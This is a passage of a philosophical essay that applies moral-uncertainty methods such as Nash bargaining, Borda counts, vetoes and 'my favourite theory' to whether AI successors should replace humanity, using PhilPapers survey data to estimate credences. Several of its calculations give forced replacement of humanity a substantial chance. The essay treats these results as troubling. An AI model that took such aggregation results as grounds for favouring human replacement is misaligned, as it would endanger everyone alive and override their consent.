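Averaging also misdescribes what is wrong with gambling with people's lives. Deontology gets an expected score of 0.6 from the Nash lottery because a lucky draw counts as a perfect outcome. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that a deontologist may think someone who recklessly endangers you has violated your rights even if you come to no harm. On that view, it is wrong to hold the lottery even if the draw is lucky.

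### A thousand times worse

Suppose the deontologist replies that forced replacement is a thousand times worse than the scores implied. Its score then falls from 0 to −999, while the other three futures keep their scores of 1, 0.95 and 0.7.

If the only options are human-only and force, the disagreement point for deontology also falls to −999. A lottery with a chance q of force then gives deontology a gain of 1,000 × (1 − q), where it used to be 1 − q, so

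N = 1,000^0.35 × q^0.4 × (1 − q)^0.6.

The new factor is about 11.2 for every lottery, so it doesn't change which one is best. The solution is still a 40% chance of force, and it would be the same if killing were a million times worse. Because the Nash solution doesn't depend on the units of each theory's utilities, totalism can't win on sheer numbers, but deontology also gains no protection from rating killing as worse.

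With four futures, the size of the penalty matters, mostly because a larger penalty makes the milder options look better. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shared future now scores 0.99995 under deontology, and gradual replacement scores 0.9997. Forced replacement may also be a thousand times worse under the person-affecting view, since everyone alive could die in it.

| Who counts force as 1,000 times worse | N for shared | N for gradual replacement |
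|---|---|---|
| Neither theory | 0.953 | 0.834 |
| Deontology | 0.970 | 0.945 |
| Deontology and the person-affecting view | 0.996 | 0.999 |

In the last row, the Nash solution is gradual replacement. The solution switches to this once force is more than about 31 times worse under both theories. Their objections to ending humanity haven't changed, but are now tiny compared with their objections to killing, so totalism's slight preference for gradual replacement determines the result. A stronger right to life therefore doesn't protect humanity here.

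The 40% lottery depends on the disagreement point falling along with the score for force. If the disagreement point stayed at 0, the deontological delegate would block any lottery with more than a 0.1% chance of force, and the bargaining solution would be about a 0.05% chance. For the disagreement point to stay at 0, the default would have to be something the delegate considers a thousand times less bad than killing, such as a natural disaster with the same death toll.

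### Four repairs

Someone who wants rights to count for more could change the scores, the method or the list of options. The table shows four such changes applied to the illustrative credences.

| Repair | Only human-only and force | All four futures |
|---|---|---|
| Very large finite penalty, Nash rule | 40% chance of force | Shared, or gradual if the person-affecting view has the same penalty |
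| Strict priority for rights, then the average | Human-only | Whichever is least likely to violate a right |
| Rankings only, Borda count | Human-only | Human-only |
| Remove options that violate rights, Nash rule | Human-only | Shared |

A very large finite penalty has more effect on expected choiceworthiness than on Nash bargaining, which ignores the units in which a theory measures value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory on which saving lives is never worth more than 100, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person has a value of -1,000. On this theory, it is always wrong to kill an innocent person for certain to save others, but an act with up to a 10% chance of killing one can be acceptable.

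This penalty works within one theory because that theory limits the value of saving lives, but totalism has no such limit. With 40% credence in totalism and 35% in deontology, the credence-weighted average favors force over the human-only future unless the penalty is at least 1.14 times totalism's range. If that range is 2.5 × 10²⁸, as in the earlier estimate, the penalty has to be about 2.9 × 10²⁸, and discovering more galaxies would increase the penalty required.

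Deontologists disagree about whether to use such numbers. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, thinks doing so gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, argues that the central ideas of simple decision theory shouldn't put deontologists off.

**Strict priority** gives each option two scores, one for violating rights and one for everything else, and uses the second only to break ties. As with an infinite penalty, any credence in deontology rules out force. But every option carries some risk of violating rights, so the first score almost always decides. If the chance of violating someone's right were one in a billion higher in the shared future than in the human-only one, the person would have to choose human-only, however much was at stake on the other theories. A slightly larger chance that AI tools are enslaved persons would reverse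 the choice.

Tarsney offers a way for absolutists to avoid this. In his example, you have tickets to a big game but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. Keeping a promise counts as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Under Tarsney's test, you must choose an option if it is at least as likely as the other to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. If the chance that you promised is 50% or more, painting passes, so you must paint. At 49%, the game is more likely than painting to be worth at least 20, so you may go.

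There is a 40% chance that totalism is true and replacing humanity by force would be enormously good. There is a 35% chance that deontology is true and sparing everyone would be at least that good, because fulfilling an absolute duty counts as infinitely good. Since 35 is less than 40, the test doesn't forbid force. It would if five percentage points of credence moved from the person-affecting view to deontology. Tarsney presents the test as a minimum that other principles could add to, and concedes that it seems too lax for a judge who thinks the defendant has a 49% chance of being innocent.

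MacAskill and colleagues recommend using only the rankings of options given by theories like Kant's. Under the Borda count, an option's score on a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, and the scores are weighted by credence in each theory. In their example, a judge is confident that a defendant is innocent, but an acquittal will cause a deadly riot. The judge has 35% credence in a utilitarian view that favors convicting, 34% in a common-sense view that favors a retrial and 31% in a deontological view that favors acquitting. The retrial wins easily because the common-sense view ranks it first and the other two views rank it second.

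Applied to replacement, the count gives human-only 0.6, shared 0.2, gradual −0.2 and forced −0.6. This result protects humanity, but only because the protective theories have more than half of the credence. Totalism ranks the futures in the opposite order, so forced replacement wins at 51% credence in totalism. The shared future never wins, because the count uses only rankings, and totalists rank it third out of four even though they find it nearly perfect.

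MacAskill and colleagues would keep the numerical scores of theories that have them and use Borda scores only for the deontologist. If every theory's scores have the same range, the four futures get deontological scores of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and the shared future wins with an average of 0.85. But the Borda scores depend on how many options are on the list. Suppose the list has fifty versions of the shared future, with human shares from 1% to 50%, and the deontologist prefers larger shares. If the person-affecting view scores every version 0.9, the version in which humans keep 50% wins. The deontologist only ranks the shares, so the length of the list determines how much a larger share counts.

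The usual answer is to weight options so that near-duplicates don't count separately. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, doubts that anyone can do this in a principled way, and describes assigning numbers to a theory that has none as "making things up". Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that the Borda count and several other rules that avoid comparing theories can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than the opposite choices on every theory the person finds plausible.

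Removing rights-violating options before the vote is the simplest fix and the closest to how deontologists think. With forced replacement removed, the Nash rule still selects the shared future. If human-only is the only option left, it wins automatically.

The drawback is that deontology gets a veto however little credence a person gives it, as it did when the default was that humanity carries on. Most people will welcome a veto on replacing humanity by force, but other theories could have vetoes on the same grounds. A view that absolutely forbids creating successors would rule out the shared future and gradual replacement, and a view on which AI tools are enslaved persons would rule out the human-only future. A person with a little credence in all of these views would have no options left.

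A minimum credence for vetoes, say 10%, would prevent theories with very little credence from blocking options. The minimum should apply to the total credence in all theories that forbid an option. Otherwise someone could split deontology's 35% into four variants of 8.75%, and none of them would have a veto. But any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and force would still be among the options for a person with 91% credence in totalism and 9% in deontology.

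### How much risk violates a right

Removing options also requires a rule about risk. Forced replacement certainly violates rights. The shared future might violate them too, if its makers expose people to AIs that could break their promises. A natural rule allows an option if its chance of violating a right is below some threshold.

Jackson and Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, object with a case about two skiers. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. You may shoot a murderer but not someone unaware of the danger, and you aren't sure which each skier is. Suppose you may not shoot if the chance of killing an innocent person is above 10%, and each skier has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one, but you may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is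 innocent is about 17%.

Some deontologists reply that the threshold should apply to each potential victim separately. A plan that exposes each of eight billion people to an independent one-in-a-million risk of being killed will kill about 8,000 of them. A 1% chance that the AIs kill everyone is a much larger risk to each person, but it leaves a 99% chance that nobody dies. A per-person threshold could allow the 8,000 deaths and forbid the 1% gamble, while a threshold for the chance of any killing could do the opposite. Lazar's *In dubious battle* compares the threshold to proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal trials and treats its problems as insurmountable.

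Tarsney shows how hard it is to tolerate small risks without giving up absolute rights. If you may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, it seems you may do so a thousand times, and may trigger all thousand risks with one button. Seemingly, you could then also press the button when exactly ten of the thousand targets are innocent, even if you know their names. That would permit killing ten named people to save 10,000. Tarsney thinks absolutists should resist the step that combines a thousand separate choices into one. Replacing humanity is a single choice that affects everybody, so a deontologist who accepts this response would be stricter about it than about the same risks taken one person at a time.

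### Authority over other people

Even if a moral parliament handled rights well, the people who would live with its verdict would have had no part in reaching it. The same objection applies to any other method of weighing moral theories in one's own head, including expected choiceworthiness.

Defenders can reply that the parliament isn't supposed to confer authority. MacAskill and colleagues call one option more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs would prefer it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt likewise ask what someone should do given their moral credences, whatever the moral truth is. Frank Jackson's example of Jill, a doctor, shows why this notion is useful. Jill can treat a patient's skin complaint with one of three drugs. The first will partly cure it. Of the other two, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient,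 but she can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the first drug, although she knows that it isn't the best one.

This reply is correct, but it gives less support to anyone who acts on the result than it gives to Jill. Her patient came to her for treatment, and the safe drug is in his interest. A ruler who forced replacement on people after careful weighing might have acted appropriately in this sense, but if deontology is true, the ruler would still have violated the rights of everyone killed. Elizabeth Harman argues that ignorance of basic moral principles doesn't excuse wrongdoing, so the ruler might not be blameless.

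Someone could try to include the objection in the model by giving deontology a score of 0 for any replacement that people haven't agreed to. Suppose a company can leave humanity alone or impose the shared future, gradual replacement or forced replacement. With the illustrative credences and a disagreement point of 0, the Nash solution is a 52% chance of imposing the shared future and a 48% chance of leaving humanity alone. People's right not to be subject to the company's lottery is then only one of the considerations that determine its odds.

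It makes more sense to treat authority as a condition that must be met before acting. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Forced replacement fails this test, and so does a lottery with forced replacement as a possible outcome. A shared future could pass if people benefited from it and had a real say in the rules. A company that built successors in secret would fail even if its guarantees turned out to be good.

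People also differ in how much risk they will accept. Lara Buchak argues that when we choose for others, we should judge the effects on them by their own attitudes to risk. If most people would give up a great deal to avoid even a 10% chance that the guarantees fail, her principle requires a person-affecting score below 0.9 for the shared future. The person running the parliament would have to ask them to find out how much lower.

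## Where the credences come from and how far surveys of philosophers move the result

The credences of 40%, 35% and 25% are made up for illustration. A starting point for better ones might be what philosophers believe, and the largest source on that is the PhilPapers Survey of October and November 2020. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, most of them faculty in English-speaking countries, 1,785 (23%) completed it.

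### What philosophers answered

One question asked respondents to choose between deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics. Consequentialists judge acts only by their consequences, so a totalist who wants to bring about the best outcome is one kind of consequentialist. Virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. Respondents could accept or lean towards one or more answers, or write in their own. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,741 people answered as follows.

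| | Everyone who chose it | Those who chose only it |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 32.05% | 19.70% |
| Consequentialism | 30.56% | 21.42% |
| Virtue ethics | 36.99% | 25.04% |

The middle column adds up to 99.6% only by coincidence, so it isn't a ready-made set of credences. Some respondents are counted in it two or three times and others not at all, and about a third did not choose exactly one of the three theories. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers, who ran the survey, accept the common complaint that their answer options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive.

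People who responded may differ from those who didn't. When the organisers corrected for gender and area of specialisation, no theory's share moved by more than about two points, but they couldn't correct for differences they had no data on.

Specialists in ethics don't agree on a theory either. In the organisers' 2009 survey, moral philosophers split 35% for deontology, 23% for consequentialism, 12% for virtue ethics and 30% for something else. *ethics data* presents two smaller and more recent studies of ethicists. The first, with 364 participants, found the theories almost evenly balanced. In the second, about 43% of 48 ethicists from 28 American universities and colleges accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics.

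### From shares to credences

Virtue ethics is the most popular theory in the PhilPapers results, but it has no delegate in the model. If we drop it and divide the credence between consequentialism and deontology, consequentialism's share rises from 31% to 30.56/(30.56 + 32.05), or 48.8%. If we count only the people who chose a single theory, its share rises to 52.1%.

Dropping virtue ethics amounts to assuming that its supporters would split between consequentialism and deontology in the same proportion as everyone else. That seems wrong for forced replacement, because it's hard to imagine a person of good character killing everybody to make room for happier minds. It makes more sense to count virtue ethicists as opponents of force, which leaves consequentialism at 30.7%. Their view of gradual replacement is less clear, since it could be seen as generous or arrogant.

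Consequentialists aren't all totalists. Some care about average welfare, some think that extra lives add less and less value, and some count only people who exist or will exist anyway. Others hesitate to apply their theory to vivid cases. When the survey asked about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five people, 22% said they would push him and 56% said they would not. Since 532 respondents chose consequentialism and 382 would push, at least 150 consequentialists did not endorse the act that the simplest version of their theory requires.

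The survey had no question about totalism or person-affecting views, and nobody seems to have polled philosophers on population ethics. Psychologists have studied ordinary people's intuitions. A commenter in *the psychology of population ethics*, an online discussion of one such study, notes that participants gave suffering more weight than happiness, but also thought that creating neutral lives was good and that adding unhappy lives could be good if it raised the average. The commenter finds these views inconsistent. They don't match those of any of the three delegates, and a strict person-affecting theorist would see nothing good in creating a neutral life.

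Leaning towards a theory is weaker than accepting it, and even someone who accepts a theory may have doubts. This matters little for the broad theories. Suppose every philosopher who chose one theory is 70% sure of it and gives 15% to each of the other two. The average credence in consequentialism is then 32.8%, close to its 32.4% share of the single-theory answers. Each of the three theories has about a third of the answers, so spreading each person's credence more evenly hardly changes the average.

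### How much the totalist credence matters

The biggest unknown is therefore how many consequentialists are totalists. The table below applies several guesses at that fraction to the PhilPapers shares. The last column covers all four futures, with a disagreement point of 0 and the remaining credence split 25:35 between the person-affecting view and deontology, as in the illustrative case.

| Reading of the survey | Credence in totalism | Chance of force, two options | Most votes, two options | Nash solution, four options |
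|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-theory answers, virtue ethics dropped, all consequentialists totalists | 52.1% | 52% | Forced | Shared |
| All answers, virtue ethics dropped, all consequentialists totalists | 48.8% | 49% | Human-only | Shared |
| All answers, virtue ethicists oppose force, all consequentialists totalists | 30.7% | 31% | Human-only | Shared |
| Same, half of consequentialists totalists | 15.3% | 15% | Human-only | Shared |
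| Same, one in ten totalists | 3.1% | 3% | Human-only | 43% shared, 57% human-only |

When the only options are a human-only future and forced replacement, both proportional chances voting and the Nash rule make the probability of forced replacement equal to the credence in totalism. Each percentage point of credence therefore adds 80 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Nobody can use these surveys to estimate a credence to within ten points.

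Almost none of this variation changes the verdict under the most-votes rule, but the verdict reverses when the credence in totalism crosses 50%. The survey puts totalism above or below 50% depending on whether we count the people who chose more than one theory, and that counting decision has no bearing on the morality of killing everyone.

Including the shared future as an option removes most of the result's sensitivity to the credences. The Nash rule selects the shared future with certainty at any credence in totalism from about 7% to about 96%, so readers of the survey whose estimates of that credence differ by a factor of three can reach the same verdict. If virtue ethicists oppose force, about 23% of consequentialists have to be totalists for the credence to reach 7%. As the credence falls below 7%, the human-only future gets a growing chance.

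The survey has no question about person-affecting views, but this matters little here. The range is 5% to 97% if all the credence outside totalism goes to deontology, and 10% to 92% if it all goes to the person-affecting view. But the wide range depends on the scores, which the survey doesn't cover. Someone who thinks that AIs would probably break their guarantees gets a much narrower range, whatever philosophers believe.

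### Choosing a favourite theory

Under "my favourite theory", the rule of following whichever theory you find most likely, the result depends on how theories are grouped. With the illustrative credences, the rule requires forced replacement if the person-affecting view and deontology count as separate theories, and the human-only future if they count as one.

Splitting totalism also reverses the verdict. Totalists need a theory of welfare, and philosophers disagree about that too. In the PhilPapers results, 53% favour an objective list, on which things like knowledge and friendship make a life better whether or not one wants them. Another 19% favour desire satisfaction, and 13% favour pleasure or experience more broadly. Totalists with different theories of welfare would fill the galaxies with different minds, so there is a good case for counting their views separately. If we divide totalism's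 40% in the same proportions, the largest version has about 25%, and deontology becomes the favourite with 35%.

Virtue ethics comes first in the surveys whether we count everyone or only people who chose one theory, and the rule then needs a verdict from a theory that the model leaves out. Without virtue ethics, deontology leads consequentialism by 558 respondents to 532 if we count everyone, but consequentialism leads by 373 to 343 if we count only people who chose one theory. Assuming that the consequentialists are totalists, the rule requires humanity's survival on the first count and its destruction on the second.

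Newberry and Ord say the rule can't work without an account of what makes two theories distinct, because the favourite might always turn out to be several theories. They discuss a close relative, "my favourite option", which selects the option most likely to be permissible. In Kira's case that is the linguine, since half of her credence is in views that allow it. On replacement, it is the human-only future, which is permissible on 60% of the illustrative credence, and splitting or merging theories doesn't change that. But "my favourite option" requires forced replacement as soon as totalism passes 50%, and it ignores how bad the wrong choice would be.

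### Doubt about AI consciousness

The PhilPapers Survey also asked which kinds of beings include some conscious members, and 1,092 philosophers answered. For the AI systems of the time, 3.39% accepted or leaned towards consciousness and 82.42% rejected it or leaned against. For future AI systems, 39.19% were in favour and 26.83% against, and the rest took neither side. The philosophers answered two years before the release of ChatGPT, so the figure for current systems is out of date, although the figure for future systems may be less so.

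Under the Nash rule with two options, a person's credence that AIs can have welfare affects totalism's influence only when it changes which option totalism prefers, because the rule ignores the size of a theory's stakes. If AIs that have welfare get 1,000 times as much of it as people do from the same resources, as in Hong's example, totalism's preference changes only when the probability that AIs have welfare falls below 0.1%.

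Expected choiceworthiness, on a fixed scale, responds gradually. Let w be the probability that AIs have welfare, and suppose that the gap between the best and worst futures would matter ten times as much on totalism as on the other theories if w were 100%. With 40% credence in totalism, force leads the human-only future by

0.4 × 10 × (1,000w − 1)/999 − 0.6.

| Probability that AIs have welfare | Chance of force, Nash rule | Lead of force, expected choiceworthiness |
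|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | +3.40 |
| 59% | 40% | +1.76 |
| 39% | 40% | +0.96 |
| 15% | 40% | About 0 |
| 3.4% | 40% | −0.47 |
| 0.05% | 0% | −0.60 |

In the survey, 39% of philosophers at least lean towards consciousness in future AIs, and 3.4% do for current ones. Among those who took a side on future AIs, the share is 59%. Reading these shares as probabilities is a leap, since a philosopher who leans towards AI consciousness might be only 55% sure of it. Still, it's alarming that the Nash rule treats a 3.4% chance that the successors feel anything as if it were a certainty. Averaging the theories after rescaling each to the same range has the same effect, because the rescaling stretches a small totalist advantage back to full size.

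Doubt about whether AI welfare counts has more effect if we treat it as a disagreement between theories. Suppose 39% of the totalist delegation thinks AI welfare counts and 61% thinks only human welfare does. The delegation's 40% share then splits into about 16% and 24%, and the chance of force with only two options falls from 40% to 16%. With all four futures, the solution changes from a guaranteed shared future to a 37% chance of one and a 63% chance of a human-only future.

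In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, uncertainty about facts belongs in the scores and uncertainty about morality belongs in the credences. Whether a silicon system feels pain looks like a factual question, while whether a non-biological mind matters morally is a moral one. But many people who doubt that AIs matter couldn't say which of these they doubt, and the choice of treatment here makes the difference between a 40% and a 16% chance of killing everyone.

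### What the public and AI researchers have been asked

Nobody seems to have polled the public or AI researchers on whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. The AIMS survey (Anthis, Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues, 2024) asked a nationally representative sample of American adults closely related questions. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% a ban on sentient AI. One in five thought some AI was already sentient. A worthy successor would presumably be both smarter than humans and sentient, so most respondents seem to oppose making one.

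The wording of such questions matters a lot. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports answers from AI researchers and the American public about AI with subjective experience. Only 31% of the public agreed with an outright government ban, less than half the 69% in the AIMS survey, though the questions and samples differed. Another 41% disagreed with a ban, but 66% wanted regulation immediately. Support for both was lower among AI researchers, of whom 66% opposed a ban and 41% favoured immediate regulation. Most of the public (59%) also thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, so some support for a ban probably comes from fear rather than from any view about whether human beings ought to continue.

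These answers are more relevant to consent than to the probability that totalism is true, which they don't measure. Deontology's score of 0.95 for the shared future assumes that most people agree to it, and a public that wants sentient AI banned hasn't agreed. The Nash rule still selects the shared future with certainty until that score falls to about 0.48, provided that gradual replacement, which people would presumably refuse as well, scores no higher. But this threshold won't matter to a deontologist who thinks consent is a condition for acting.

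Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked for predictions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares a Harvard audience with a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Asked how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The Harvard audience's mean before the event was 50.5%, but people who go to an event about existential risk are not a random sample, and neither are people who attend events in favour of successors. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes Faggella's invite-only symposium, where the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to remain a tool, and Faggella called him brave for entering the room.

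Predictions can't provide credences in moral theories, but they might help to set the disagreement point. If the default is a race, using the researchers' median answer of 5% as the chance of forced replacement gives a 29% chance of the shared future, while using their mean of 16.2% gives 94%. Even this use is doubtful, because the researchers weren't asked what would happen if negotiations failed. The question also covered futures in which the AIs feel nothing, which a totalist would score far below a flourishing AI civilisation.

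### Whether to defer to philosophers

Surveys of philosophers matter here only if a person has reason to move their credences towards those of philosophers. The case for doing so is the usual one for trusting experts. Philosophers have spent years on arguments most people have never heard, and they know which objections have answers. Surveying many of them might also reduce the effect of any one person's quirks. But it can't remove any bias against totalism that comes from a personal interest in humanity's survival, because philosophers share that interest with most people.

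*An empirical perspective on moral expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries and found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise. This is weak evidence that such expertise exists, since members of most professions would say their training is valuable.

A more careful argument for deference starts from disagreement. Rowland's *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* examines the conciliatory view, which says that people must revise a belief when someone they should regard as equally well placed to judge disagrees with them. Katia Vavova's *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (2014) holds that this view may require agnosticism about hard questions such as the correct theory of right action. An agnostic about the survey's three theories would give each a credence of about a third, close to what the survey found. If that person also treats consequentialism as totalism,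 the two-option lottery gives force a 33% chance.

Vavova thinks the conciliatory view doesn't require us to suspend judgement about everything, because when a disagreement goes deep enough, we have no grounds for judging that the other side is as reliable as we are. An ordinary person could apply this to someone who sincerely thinks it would be right to kill everybody. It would be harder to apply to totalists in philosophy departments, who agree with their colleagues about most practical matters and would probably reject force anyway because it is so risky.

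The strongest objection to deference, to my mind, comes from the numbers themselves.

No theory has the support of more than 37% of respondents, so if one of the three is true, most of these experts are wrong, which weakens the case for trusting their judgement. Bourget and Chalmers did not claim that their survey results were a guide to the truth, because they thought it unclear whether philosophy converges on it. Many respondents also held views that cast doubt on deferring to experts. About 70% thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 26% accepted or leaned towards moral anti-realism, on which there may be no moral facts for an expert to know.

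The respondents' opinions aren't independent either. More than half of them work in the United States and four-fifths describe themselves as analytic philosophers, so many had similar teachers and read the same books. A thousand opinions formed this way are weaker evidence than a thousand formed separately. Few respondents are experts on the relevant question, since most philosophers don't work on population ethics. Their opinions also change over time. Among people who answered both the 2009 and 2020 surveys, support for consequentialism fell by about four points and support for virtue ethics rose by about four. Someone who deferred completely to the respondents would have had to lower the two-option chance of force to match.

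Ethicists agree much more about cases than about theories. In the studies presented in *ethics data*, 85% of those who worked on punishment wanted capital punishment to be illegal, and nearly all the participants thought governments were justified in allowing same-sex marriage, although the same people were divided over normative theory. This suggests that the best way to defer to ethicists on replacement is to ask them about it directly. If 98% of them rejected forced replacement, including most consequentialists, it would be absurd to treat the consequentialists' support for their theory as a reason to give force a 31% chance.

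Until somebody runs that survey, a person might give philosophers' theoretical views some weight without fully adopting them. Suppose someone has 5% credence in totalism, reads the existing survey as implying 15%, and averages the two to get 10%. If all four futures are available, the Nash solution changes from a 70% chance of the shared future to certainty. If only two are available, the chance of forced replacement doubles from 5% to 10%, which adds 400 million expected deaths based on a guess about how many consequentialists are totalists. Someone who starts at 60% and does the same ends up at about 38%, and the most-votes rule then selects a human-only future instead of forced replacement.
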